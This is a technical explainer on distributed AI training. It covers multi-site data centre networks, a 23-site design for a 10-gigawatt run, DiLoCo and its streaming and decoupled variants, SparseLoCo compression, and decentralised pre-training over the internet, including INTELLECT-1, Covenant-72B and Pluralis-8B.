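In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its new Fairwater data centre in Atlanta to another in Wisconsin, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* puts at roughly 700 miles (1,130 km) away. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a network with 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre, some new and some repurposed. Microsoft expects to connect more sites and designed the system for models with hundreds of trillions of parameters.

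Microsoft says the two sites can work together on a single job, but its announcement doesn't name a model trained across both. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes a more flexible use, assigning pre-training, fine-tuning and other work to whichever site has free chips. A fast network between data centres helps with this too, so building one doesn't prove that a developer has trained one model on all of them at once.

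Meta is expanding in a similar direction. *OCP Summit 2026* (Sunkad and Baldonado, 2026) describes a layer of petabit-capacity switches for clusters that span several sites, as well as regional networks for longer distances.

Smaller companies are also building such links. WhiteFiber, a cloud provider, has joined two data centres 83 km apart. Its supplier DriveNets calls this the first commercial deployment of its kind, according to Haim's *Inside WhiteFiber's long-distance scale-across deployment* (2026). WEKA's *Scaling AI Across Sites* (2026) gives a capacity of 136 Tb/s and a round-trip delay of 0.9 milliseconds. The delay is plausible, since light in fibre would take 0.83 milliseconds. The capacity and the claim to be first come only from companies that sell the technology.

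If the link carries 136 Tb/s in each direction, it has 27 times the bandwidth that the DeepSeek-V3 example needs for gradients on 16,384 chips, but only about a fortieth of the bandwidth that 100,000 chips would need if the experts were split between the sites.

Packet loss and delay can make long links perform worse than their rated capacity suggests. Li and colleagues found that packets were lost more than 20 times as often between Meta's regions as inside a building. Many AI networks resend a lost packet and everything sent after it. At 1 Tb/s and with the 21-millisecond round trip of NVIDIA's test, a chip cluster would send 2.6 GB before it could detect a missing packet. Congestion warnings arrive just as late, so Meta's longest links use switches with large buffers, which can hold data until the congestion clears.

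Distance also slows communication that relies on many small messages. A standard all-reduce passes data around a ring of chips in many small pieces, and each piece that crosses between sites adds a delay. In one of Li and colleagues' simulations, with 1,024 GPUs in each data-parallel group, these delays made training with complete replicas much slower once the delay between buildings reached a millisecond. Combining the gradients within each site first avoids most of these crossings.

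### A design for 23 sites

Epoch AI has worked out how a developer might train a model with 10 gigawatts of power if no single location could supply it. The design spreads 3.7 million GPUs, in about 51,000 NVL72 racks, across 23 sites in the eastern United States. Each site would be next to an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. Many such plants run only when demand peaks, and one in Maryland generates 2% of what it could produce in a year. A fibre network 4,800 km long would join the sites in a ring.

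The developer would train an MoE model with 72 trillion total parameters, 4 trillion of them active, on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days. Each site would hold complete replicas of the model and process a share of the batch proportional to its computing power. With 1.1 billion tokens per batch, a step would take about 4.8 seconds.

After each step, the sites would combine their gradients by passing pieces around the ring in both directions. Each link would carry about one complete gradient each way, or roughly 1.15 petabits. At 6 petabits per second, this would take 190 milliseconds, and network latency would add 24 milliseconds. The exchange would take less than 5% as long as the step's computation. Even if all the chips sat idle during every exchange, the run would take at most five days longer.

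The estimated cost of the network is small compared with the rest of the project:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Installing 4,800 km of fibre | $0.29 billion |
| Switches at the 23 sites | $0.12 billion |
| Building the data centres | $90 billion |
| NVL72 racks | $150 billion |

The network would add less than 1% to the construction cost. Even if Epoch AI had underestimated the network's price by a factor of ten, it would add less than 5%.

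The formula for two sites also works for a ring of this kind, and it gives an average bandwidth requirement of about 240 Tb/s. Epoch AI chose 25 times as much so that the exchange could be short without overlapping with computation. Developers who managed to overlap most of the exchange with computation could use far less fibre.

The assumed batch size of 1.1 billion tokens is less conservative, because it is extrapolated from small training runs. If the largest useful batch were a tenth of that size, each step would last about half a second, and the same exchange would take nearly half as long as the computation. Engineers would then have to rely on overlapping the exchange with computation or build an even faster network.

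Hardware failures would be a bigger problem. At the best rate Meta has reported, one interruption every 54,000 GPU-hours, a run with 3.7 million GPUs would stop about once every 53 seconds. Spreading the chips across several sites wouldn't make them fail more often than on one campus, although the long links would add further points of failure.

### Single campuses and the shortage of power

Epoch AI considers the 23-site run feasible but expects companies to prefer a single campus if they can get enough power for one. Training across distant sites complicates scheduling, saving checkpoints and keeping replicas in step. The developer also has to get permits from many authorities and find skilled workers and materials in many places.

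A campus is also a safer investment because it can run any training method, and methods that suit distant sites work just as well on it. But if researchers discovered a better kind of model that required chips to exchange much more data, a company with widely scattered data centres might be unable to train it efficiently.

Construction so far fits this expectation. According to Epoch AI's directory of data centres, Meta's Prometheus extends the length of a business park in Ohio. It has 471 megawatts of power for computing equipment and should eventually have 1,022. SpaceX's Colossus 2 has a reported capacity of more than a gigawatt. Crusoe, which builds data centres, has planned a site in Wyoming that starts at 1.8 gigawatts and could grow to 10.

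Power shortages push developers to spread training across several data centres. John Ketchum, who runs the utility company NextEra, has said that some US sites could readily support one gigawatt, but that five would "take some work". Requests to connect more than 200 megawatts to the grid can take over 55 months to process. Even the highest-capacity transmission lines in the United States carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances.

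Utilities also have a financial reason to prefer several smaller customers. Supplying a huge campus may require new power lines and power stations, and the utility could be left paying for them if demand for AI falls or the customer goes bankrupt. It could more easily find new buyers for a few hundred megawatts in each of several regions.

Smaller sites can also use existing grid capacity. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the US grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres that agreed to reduce their consumption for about 22 hours a year. A training run over many sites could adapt to these reductions by giving a site a smaller share of each batch while its local grid was under strain.

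Companies that have begun to connect distant sites mention the same pressures. Microsoft says it is building the second Fairwater site so far from the first because of the availability of land and power. Li and colleagues write that grid limits prevent single locations from supporting hundreds of thousands of GPUs in a synchronous run, so Meta must expand to other regions. That seems too strong as a general rule, since Prometheus already has hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one campus. It is more plausible for the next generation of models, which the team expects to need millions of GPUs.

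Epoch AI expects developers to use a single site when they need up to about a gigawatt, and to connect several sites when they need more than 10 gigawatts in total. Each connected site would have between a few hundred megawatts and a few gigawatts. Between those levels, the choice probably depends on how much power a company can secure in one place and how soon.

### Reinforcement learning across sites

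Pre-training is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites. Developers usually improve the model afterwards with *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates answers to many problems, a program or another model scores them, and the optimiser adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Much of the work is generating the answers, which different sites can do without exchanging data.

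A typical arrangement would have one site for training and several for generating text:

1. The training site sends its current weights to the generating sites.
2. Each generating site writes answers to its own set of problems and scores them.
3. The generating sites return the answers and scores.
4. The training site updates the model and sends out the new weights.

The weights are by far the largest item to send. A model with a trillion parameters, stored in one byte each, is 1 TB in size and takes 8 seconds to send at 1 Tb/s. A site that writes 50 tokens per second for each answer would need almost 17 minutes to produce a 50,000-token answer, so it could receive many weight updates in that time. At 4 bytes per token, 100 million tokens of answers come to only 0.4 GB, which would cross the same link in about 3 milliseconds.

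By comparison, pre-training in the DeepSeek-V3 example requires exchanging 1.3 TB of gradients every 2.1 seconds. A 1 Tb/s link would need almost 11 seconds for each exchange, so the chips would spend most of their time waiting. In reinforcement learning, the sites that generate answers can keep working with the old weights while the new ones arrive. Some answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model, which the training method has to tolerate.

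Generating sites also need less hardware for each copy of the model, because they hold only its weights and some working memory instead of the full training state. The training site still has to combine gradients at every step and needs the same fast local network as in pre-training.

As developers devote more of their computing to reinforcement learning, less of that computing has to happen in one place. Epoch AI assumed that its 10-gigawatt cluster would do only pre-training because this was the most demanding test. In practice, it expects much of such a cluster's computing to go to reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data, both of which the sites can do separately.

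## Training with less frequent synchronisation

In reinforcement learning, distant sites can keep working for a while with slightly outdated weights. Similarly, in pre-training, each replica can take many training steps on its own before the replicas combine their results. If this produces equally good models, then replicas don't have to combine their gradients at every step, and the fourth premise of the argument for centralisation is false.

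The best-known method for synchronising less often is DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023. When NVIDIA split the training of Nemotron-4 340B between Chicago and Virginia, the two sites still pooled their gradients at every step, so the main question was speed. DiLoCo changes the model's updates, so researchers also have to check whether it produces a worse model.

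### One round of DiLoCo

Suppose M replicas, each at its own site, start a round with the same weights, θ_old. The round has five stages:

1. Each replica takes H ordinary training steps on its own share of the text, without contacting the others. Replica m ends with the weights θₘ.
2. Each replica subtracts its new weights from the old ones. The difference, Δₘ = θ_old − θₘ, is its *outer gradient*.
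3. An all-reduce averages the outer gradients: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) / M.
4. A second optimiser, the *outer optimiser*, treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ_old.
5. Every replica starts the next round from the updated weights.

The outer optimiser is usually gradient descent with Nesterov momentum, which keeps a running total, v, of past outer gradients:

v_new = μ × v_old + Δ

θ_new = θ_old − η × (Δ + μ × v_new)

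The momentum μ is typically 0.9. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (Charles, Teston and colleagues, 2025) used outer learning rates η from 0.2 to 1. With μ = 0 and η = 1, the method just averages the replicas' weights, which gives noticeably worse models.

The table follows a single weight through two rounds with two replicas, μ = 0.9 and η = 0.5.

| Round | Starting value | Replica 1 ends at | Replica 2 ends at | Average outer gradient | Running total v | New value |
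|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 9.40 | 9.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 9.62 |
| 2 | 9.62 | 9.12 | 9.32 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 9.08 |

The replicas moved by 0.40 on average in both rounds. The outer optimiser moved the shared weight by 0.38 in the first round and 0.54 in the second, because momentum had built up in the same direction.

The replicas exchange as much data as in an ordinary gradient exchange, but only once every H steps. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), the first DiLoCo experiments used up to 500 local steps with only a small loss of quality. Later experiments have mostly used between 24 and 100.

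Synchronous training of the model shaped like DeepSeek-V3 on 16,384 H100s at two sites needed 5 terabits per second in each direction. Synchronising only every 100 steps (H = 100) reduces the average to 50 gigabits per second (Gb/s). But in plain DiLoCo the replicas send everything at the end of the round and wait for the result. Over a 50 Gb/s link, this would take about three and a half minutes, as long as the 100 training steps, so the chips would be idle half the time.

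### Streaming DiLoCo

Douillard, Donchev and colleagues (2025), in *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication*, made three changes to remove this delay.

Streaming DiLoCo divides the model into fragments of a few layers each, which the replicas synchronise in turn. With two fragments and 100 local steps between exchanges of each, the replicas might exchange one fragment at steps 100 and 200 and the other at steps 150 and 250. The total amount of data stays the same, but the link carries less at once. In a model with 108 layers and three layers per fragment, the peak load on the link is a thirty-sixth of that in plain DiLoCo.

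The chips also keep training while a fragment is in transit. When the updated fragment arrives a few steps later, each replica blends it with its own version:

new fragment = α × local version + (1 − α) × shared version

A replica would not incorporate the other replicas' updates if α were 1, and it would lose its own updates to that fragment made during the transfer if α were 0.

Finally, the replicas send each number in the outer gradient in 4 bits, one for its sign and three for its approximate size, but add the numbers in 32-bit precision. Douillard and colleagues found no loss of quality from this, even in models with a billion parameters. In the DeepSeek-V3 example, going from 16 bits to 4 would cut the average bandwidth from 50 to about 13 Gb/s.

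In simulations of models with 1 to 100 billion parameters, Streaming DiLoCo needed a link of 1 to 5 Gb/s between sites for the chips to spend 95% of their time computing, while standard training needed 100 to 300 Gb/s. The simulations left out the local networks inside each site. The real training runs were smaller, with up to 4 billion parameters and two replicas, and each replica ran on a group of closely connected chips.

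The fragments may also keep training stable. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) reports experiments that overlapped communication with five training steps but synchronised the whole model at once. Training a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way broke down after about 900 steps with H = 100 and about 500 steps with H = 30.

DiLoCo also needs more memory, because each site stores a second copy of the weights and the outer optimiser's running total. Together these take 8 bytes per parameter in 32-bit precision. For a trillion-parameter model, this adds 8 TB to the usual 16 TB of training state. With Streaming DiLoCo, the servers can keep most of this extra data in their CPUs' memory, because the chips need only the fragment they are synchronising. For a model with 100 billion parameters, Douillard and colleagues calculate that this arrangement would take up only 2% more of the chips' own memory.

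### Decoupled DiLoCo

In both versions, the replicas still wait for one another at each exchange, so one failed or slow replica can hold up the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Google's Decoupled DiLoCo team, 2026) removes this dependence. It divides the chips into *learners*, each of which holds at least one complete replica and trains at its own pace. A central *syncer* runs on ordinary CPUs and holds the shared weights.

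In the main experiments, the model had 24 fragments, and one was due for synchronisation at every step:

1. Each learner regularly reports how many steps and tokens it has processed since it last received each fragment.
2. When a fragment is due, the syncer waits for reports from a *minimum quorum* of learners, usually just one.
3. It then allows a short grace period for others to report, provided the whole exchange still fits within two training steps.
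4. The syncer collects the fragment from the learners that have reported, combines their outer gradients and applies the outer optimiser. Learners that processed more tokens count for more.
5. It sends the new fragment to all the learners, which swap it in when it arrives.

The learners keep training throughout. If a learner stops for a short time, it resumes with its old weights and catches up as new fragments arrive. After a longer failure, it copies the weights and optimiser state from a healthy learner.

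The grace period was essential. In one test, eight learners used two generations of TPU, and the slowest ran 18% behind the fastest even before the team added random delays. Waiting for all eight gave a goodput of 84%. Accepting a quorum of one without a grace period raised goodput to 100%, but the model's average score on image benchmarks fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Adding the grace period kept goodput at 100% and brought the score back up to 37.0.

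The team also simulated how hardware failures would affect very large runs, assuming each chip fails once a year on average. With 1.2 million chips, one would fail every 26 seconds. The table gives the resulting goodput. In "elastic" training, the system removes the group of chips affected by a failure and continues with the others after a short pause.

| Training method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
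|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, not elastic | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| Standard, elastic | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 2 learners | 94% | 70% | 54% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| Decoupled DiLoCo, 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The chip counts, failures and goodput figures are all simulated, while the actual training ran on roughly a thousand chips. To test how failures affect a model, the team replayed the simulated failures during training. Learners lost part of their batch or dropped out and rejoined, as they would have in the larger system.

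Google's simulation uses a failure rate about six times as high as the best rate Meta has reported. At Meta's rate, a cluster of a million GPUs would have failures about as often as a cluster of 160,000 simulated chips. With failures that rare, eight learners would raise goodput by about 10 percentage points over elastic training, compared with 30 points in the simulation of 1.2 million chips.

Learners can also join partway through a run. In one test with a 2-billion-parameter model, the team doubled the number of learners from four to eight for half of the computation, to imitate chips that are available only at certain times. This cut training time by 25%. The same extra chips did not speed up standard training, because adding them caused too much delay.

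### Model quality

The table compares standard training with Decoupled DiLoCo, using eight learners and no simulated failures. The scores are averages over seven text benchmarks and seven image benchmarks.

| Model | Training tokens (billions) | Text, standard | Text, Decoupled DiLoCo | Images, standard | Images, Decoupled DiLoCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 2 billion parameters | 26 | 55.1 | 54.4 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
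| Dense, 5 billion | 72 | 62.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| Dense, 9 billion | 141 | 67.8 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 55.3 |
| MoE, 2.8 billion active | 170 | 68.4 | 67.9 | 54.9 | 55.1 |

Text scores were practically equal with Decoupled DiLoCo and standard training. The dense models did slightly worse on images with Decoupled DiLoCo at all three sizes, but longer training seems to remove this gap. After training on a trillion tokens, the 5-billion-parameter model scored 58.7 on images with standard training and 58.8 with Decoupled DiLoCo. With failures simulated for 1.2 million chips, Decoupled DiLoCo scored 58.6. A larger MoE model, with 3.8 billion active parameters, also performed about as well with Decoupled DiLoCo as with standard training.

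Results after fine-tuning were less consistent. The 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo scored lower than the standard model on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge (18.6 against 21.4), but higher on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems (35.4 against 23.8). Gaps this large in opposite directions may be mostly chance, and they make it hard to rule out small differences in quality.

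### The cost of adding learners

Quality falls as the number of replicas grows. Charles and colleagues measured this most systematically, using dense models, H = 30 and settings tuned separately for each combination. The table shows the difference in loss from standard training, where lower is better.

| Parameters | 1 replica | 2 replicas | 4 replicas | 8 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
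| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |

The penalty for synchronising less often shrinks as models get larger. With two replicas, DiLoCo slightly outperformed standard training at 2.4 billion parameters, and again in test runs at 4 and 10 billion.

That advantage comes from the outer optimiser's momentum, which improves training, rather than from communicating less. DiLoCo with a single replica, which saves no communication, did better still, and a developer with one large cluster could use the same technique. Compared with using a single replica, training the 2.4-billion-parameter model with two replicas raised the loss by about 0.3%, and using eight raised it by 1.5%.

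Small differences in loss can represent a lot of computation. Interpolating between the standard models in the same study suggests that standard training could have matched eight replicas with about 29% less compute at 550 million parameters and about 20% less at 2.4 billion. Epoch AI estimates a larger penalty, with the move from one replica to eight equivalent to needing 1.5 times the compute. If the penalty kept growing at that rate, 10,000 replicas would need about six times as much compute as centralised training. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the experiments, which stopped at eight replicas.

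One reason for the penalty is that the learners update the model in different directions. Decoupled DiLoCo reports that the learners' outer gradients were nearly perpendicular to one another. The average of M perpendicular vectors of equal length is 1/√M as long as each vector, or 35% with eight learners and 25% with sixteen. The shared weights therefore move less as the number of learners grows.

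To counter this, the team averaged the lengths and directions of the outer gradients separately for most of the model. With 16 learners and 2 billion parameters, this raised the average image score from 28.2 to 33.6, but eight learners reached 37.6. Larger models and longer training might narrow the remaining gap, as they did in the other tests, but developers still have good reason to prefer a few large learners to many small ones.

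### Balancing experts at separate sites

MoE models pose an additional problem because the penalty that keeps a router from overloading a few experts depends on how many tokens each expert receives. In standard training, the chips can count these tokens across all replicas, but in Decoupled DiLoCo each learner counts only its own.

Local counts of expert use can cause the router to balance load poorly. *φ-Balancing for Mixture-of-Experts Training* (2026) describes significant bias in estimates of expert use from a small batch. *EMO* (2026) is an MoE model that restricts all the tokens of a document to a shared pool of experts. Its training became unstable when researchers balanced the load over only a few documents at a time, and counting across replicas solved the problem.

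EMO is an unusual case because local balancing spreads a document's tokens over many experts, which conflicts with EMO's shared pools. A DiLoCo learner also processes far more than a few documents. If eight learners split DeepSeek's batches of 63 million tokens, each would process about 8 million per step, enough for a good estimate as long as every site used the same mix of text. Local balancing could be harder if the sites trained on different languages or subjects.

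Decoupled DiLoCo calls its success with MoE models "potentially surprising" for this reason. The result is encouraging, but it covers only two model sizes.

### Training over long distances

Decoupled DiLoCo also reports training a dense 12-billion-parameter model with eight learners spread over four regions of the United States. Each step took about as long as it did with all the learners in one data centre. Standard training across the same regions was more than 10 to 20 times slower.

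The team hadn't reserved extra bandwidth between the regions and describes the comparison as somewhat contrived. NVIDIA's run between Chicago and Virginia lost little speed, so standard training can also work well over a suitable link. Decoupled DiLoCo's main advantage is that it can use links that weren't built for training. In a simulation with a 5-billion-parameter model, two sites and one-second steps, it needed 1.7 Gb/s to keep the chips computing 90% of the time, or 0.43 Gb/s with 4-bit exchanges, while standard training needed 104 Gb/s.

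Even between continents, bandwidth would be a much greater obstacle than signal delay. If two sites 10,000 km apart trained a model with 30 billion parameters over a 25 Gb/s link, a complete exchange of 16-bit gradients would take about 19 seconds, while the signal delay would be about 0.05 seconds. Exchanging 4-bit outer gradients every 100 steps instead would reduce the average transfer time to about 0.05 seconds per step.

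### From small models to a trillion parameters

The controlled comparisons used far less compute than frontier training runs. The largest run by Charles and colleagues, a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, took about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs. DeepSeek-V3 took roughly 275 times as much. The gap is wider for MoE models, where Google's larger model took about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, around a six-hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's compute.

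DiLoCo did better relative to standard training as dense models grew, but it is less certain that this trend also applies to very sparse models. In DeepSeek-V3, each routed expert receives only about 3% of the tokens, so if eight learners split the batch, each learner's copy of an expert would receive about 0.4% of it. These copies could drift apart more between exchanges than the copies of the attention blocks, which process every token in their learner's share. Testing this would require a much larger MoE model and a comparison with standard training on the same data.

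### A complete replica for every learner

DiLoCo reduces only the traffic between replicas, which NVIDIA already sends over the slower network outside the rack. Within each replica, chips still have to exchange data at every layer. An MoE model needs just as many all-to-alls whether its replicas synchronise every step or every hundred steps.

Each learner must also hold all the model's parameters, including experts that its tokens rarely use. If each replica were the size of the EUROPA consortium's on JUPITER, each learner would need a well-networked cluster of 384 GPUs, and eight learners would need about 3,100 GPUs.

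A server with eight B200s has roughly 1.5 TB of memory, enough for the training state of a model with about 90 billion parameters, before counting activations. Developers training a larger model on single servers at separate sites would have to split each replica across sites and send activations over the slow links at every step.

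## Training over the ordinary internet

Training is hardest to distribute when the computers are connected only by the ordinary internet. Participants may contribute rented servers, university machines or home computers, and any of these machines can drop out without warning.

Epoch AI illustrates the problem with a model like DeepSeek-V3, plain data parallelism and a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s):

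number of steps = 14.8 trillion tokens / 63 million tokens per batch ≈ 235,000

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion parameters × 32 bits / 60 Mb/s ≈ 8 days

total time = 235,000 × 8 days ≈ 5,000 years

The factor of 2 is there because each participant sends its gradient and receives the combined result. The exchanges would have to be almost 20,000 times faster to finish in 100 days.

### Compressing the exchange

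DiLoCo provides part of this saving by letting replicas take many steps between exchanges. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues added heavy compression in a method called SparseLoCo, which they describe in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining* (2025). At the end of each round, a replica compresses its outer gradient (the change in its weights since the last exchange) as follows:

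1. It adds the outer gradient to 95% of whatever it left unsent in earlier rounds.
2. It cuts each weight matrix into blocks of 64 × 64 numbers and selects the largest few in each block, ignoring their signs. This is *top-k sparsification*.
3. It rounds each selected number to one of four levels, which takes only 2 bits. This is *quantisation*.
4. It sends the rounded numbers and their positions, and saves the difference between the full total and what it sent. This is *error feedback*.

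With Δ for the outer gradient, e for the unsent remainder and Q for the rounding,

sent = Q(top-k(0.95 × e_old + Δ))

e_new = 0.95 × e_old + Δ − sent

The table tracks a block of only four numbers and leaves out the rounding to four levels. The replica sends one of these numbers each round.

| | Number 1 | Number 2 | Number 3 | Number 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1, outer gradient | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
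| Round 1, sent | 0.90 | – | – | – |
| Round 2, outer gradient | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.20 | 0.10 |
| Round 2, including 95% of the remainder | 0.30 | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.20 |
| Round 2, sent | – | 0.88 | – | – |

Error feedback delays the smaller changes instead of discarding them. In tests with a 512-million-parameter model and eight replicas, SparseLoCo sent 17 MB per exchange and reached a loss of 2.70. DiLoCo sent 512 MB and reached 2.76, while standard training reached 2.69. Selecting the same share of numbers at random raised SparseLoCo's loss to 2.98.

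Surprisingly, SparseLoCo produces a better model than DiLoCo while sending less data. Sarfi and colleagues suggest that the unsent remainder does the same job as the outer optimiser's momentum, because both accumulate changes over many rounds. More replicas still reduce quality, and with 50 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo's best loss rose from 2.78 with eight replicas to 2.88 with 32.

The largest run with this method sent 64 of the 4,096 numbers in each block. Each number sent took 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so each block shrank by a factor of 146, from 131,072 bits to 896. With these settings and 30 steps between exchanges, the uploads in Epoch AI's example would take about 220 days instead of thousands of years.

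Downloads could take longer because replicas select different numbers. In the simplest version, each replica downloads every other replica's message, so the amount of data it downloads grows with the number of participants.

### The largest runs

The table lists the main pre-training runs over the internet, all with dense models. The compute figures are six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, except the Pluralis-8B figure, which its developers measured.

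| Run | Date | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens | Hardware at one time | Main way of reducing traffic | Compute (FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 | 1 trillion | Up to 14 servers with 8 H100s each | DiLoCo every 100 steps, 8-bit numbers | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience 40B | 2025 | 40 | 1.2 trillion | – | Compressed exchange at every step | 2.9 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 | 1.1 trillion | About 17 servers with 8 B200s each | SparseLoCo every 30 steps | 4.8 × 10²³ |
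| Pluralis-8B | June 2026 | 8.6 | 500 billion | About 100 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs | Pipeline with compressed activations | 3.1 × 10²² |
| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | 13 | 62 billion | – | Pipeline with compressed activations | 5 × 10²¹ |

The company Prime Intellect organised the training of INTELLECT-1, which the *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (2024) calls the first globally trained model of its size. The servers trained for about 38 minutes at a time, then exchanged data for 8.3 minutes.

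Covenant AI reduced this delay with a model seven times larger. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) report in *Covenant-72B* that each 20 minutes of training was followed by a 70-second exchange, so the GPUs were computing 94.5% of the time. Anyone with suitable hardware could join. A program scored participants' updates on small samples of text and accepted up to 20 per round. The scores also determined participants' rewards, which the blockchain network Bittensor paid out.

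The connections were probably faster than the reported limits of 500 Mb/s for downloads and 110 Mb/s for uploads. A compressed update for 72 billion parameters is about 2 GB, which would take 143 seconds to upload at 110 Mb/s. Downloading 19 others at 500 Mb/s would take about ten minutes. The reported 70 seconds would make more sense if the limits applied to each GPU, which would give a server with eight GPUs about 4 Gb/s for downloads.

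Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which trained on almost twice as many tokens. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Covenant-72B scored 80.6% and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3%. These results are good evidence that this kind of training can produce a competent large model. They don't show how much the method reduces quality, because the two models used different data and Llama 2 dates from 2023.

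The earlier runs did much worse on MMLU. INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7%. Consilience scored 24.2%, about what random guessing would give on the test's four-option questions. Nous Research, which ran Consilience, treated it mainly as a demonstration that training at this scale was possible. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, the company announced that it would move on to training several new models in parallel.

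### Splitting a model among small machines

Each Covenant participant needed a full replica of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of a 72-billion-parameter model takes 1.15 TB, most of the 1.5 TB of GPU memory on a server with eight B200s. A much larger model, or participants with only one consumer GPU each, would require splitting a replica across the internet.

Pipeline parallelism suits training over the ordinary internet best because each machine sends activations to only one other machine at a time. The design in *SWARM Parallelism* puts copies of each pipeline stage on several machines, so the others can take over the work when one leaves.

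*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the company Pluralis built on this idea. Pluralis-8B had seven pipeline stages. Outside contributors with a 24 GB GPU and a 200 Mb/s connection could hold a copy of any of the five middle stages. The activations sent between two stages for a 4,096-token passage would normally total 671 megabits and take over three seconds to send at that speed.

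Pluralis reduced this a hundredfold by changing the model. Each block in a transformer adds its output to the token's vector. In Pluralis-8B, every block's output has to be a combination of the same 51 or so fixed directions, so the sum of the outputs is too:

token's vector = known starting vector + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + … + c₅₁u₅₁

Every machine has the directions u and the starting vector, so a stage sends only the 51 coefficients c instead of 5,120 numbers, and the next stage can rebuild the vector exactly. This restriction makes the model less flexible, with 8.6 billion adjustable parameters rather than the roughly 12 billion it would have without it.

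Machines holding the same stage also had to keep their weights similar. Every 20 steps they averaged a different 5% of the weights, so covering all of them took 400 steps. Training continued during the exchange.

Over 40 days, 330 contributor machines took part, constantly joining and leaving. The system processed about 170,000 tokens per second, 63% of what a cluster of H100s with the same total peak speed would achieve on a similar model. Its loss was only slightly higher than that of a reference run on a dedicated cluster. The reference model had the same restrictions, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines, not of compression. It covers only the first 27,000 of the 60,000 steps, because the reference run stopped there.

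The run also depended heavily on Pluralis' own hardware. The company ran the first and last stages, which had 30% of the total peak speed, and four machines in each middle stage. If these were as fast as its other machines, Pluralis supplied about 56% of the computing power. The whole system was only about as fast, at peak, as 40 H100s.

Avraham and colleagues argue that larger models would make training over the internet easier. By the square-cube law, wider layers do more computation for each number they send, which also leaves more time to hide network delays. However, small GPUs can hold only a few layers each, so a deeper model needs more stages, and each stage adds another trip over the internet.

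### Putting experts on different machines

An MoE model's experts are separate networks, so participants with small machines could divide them among themselves. But tokens need different experts at every layer, so their data would have to travel between machines repeatedly. DeepSeek-V3 generates about 20 MB of expert traffic per token, so a machine with a 200 Mb/s connection could send enough data for only about one token per second, even without network delays.

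A pipeline doesn't solve this problem if a single layer is too big for one machine. The training state of one MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 180 GB, which nearly fills four 48 GB GPUs. Adding experts increases the memory a stage needs but not its computation per token, so the advantage that Avraham and colleagues expect from larger models applies mainly to dense ones.

*Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes SPES, a method that avoids sending tokens between machines. Every machine stores all the weights but trains only its own experts and the shared parts of the model. It can still run a token through the other experts, whose weights stay frozen until the next exchange. At each exchange, the machines average their shared parts and collect the latest version of each expert from the machine that trained it.

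With SPES, a machine needs gradients and optimiser state only for the parameters it trains. For a model with 2.1 billion parameters on 16 single-GPU machines, SPES used 35 GB of memory per machine, against 55 GB for DiLoCo. In a controlled test with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, SPES averaged 50.95% on eight benchmarks, against 50.02% for centralised training and 49.79% for DiLoCo. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

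SPES has two limitations for very large models:

- **Memory.** Every machine still needs all the weights. By Zhang and colleagues' count, these make up a quarter of the training state, so SPES can never save more than three-quarters. A 16-bit copy of a trillion-parameter model would take up 2 TB on every machine.
- **Training data per expert.** Each expert learns only from tokens on its own machine. With 16 machines and two of 16 experts per token, an expert learns from less than 1% of the training text. Early in training, the team partly compensated by moving each expert's weights towards those of similar experts, which raised the average score by two points.

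The test machines also had Ethernet connections of 13 to 17 Gb/s, at least 65 times as fast as Pluralis' minimum, and the largest model had 9 billion parameters. SparseLoCo has also nearly matched the loss of standard training with an MoE model, but that model had only 645 million parameters and each replica held all of them.

### Gathering enough computing power

In December 2025, Epoch AI judged that bandwidth was unlikely to stop internet training from growing much larger. INTELLECT-1 used only DiLoCo and 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI calculated that switching to 4-bit numbers and sending only a quarter of them would allow a model eight times larger. If the training text grew in proportion, the run could use 64 times as much compute. Overlapping the exchange with training could add another factor of four. Developers haven't tested all these methods together at scale, and some reduce quality.

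Even with both improvements, a run would use about 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, a thirtieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Reaching the frontier would therefore take stronger compression, such as SparseLoCo's, or faster connections.

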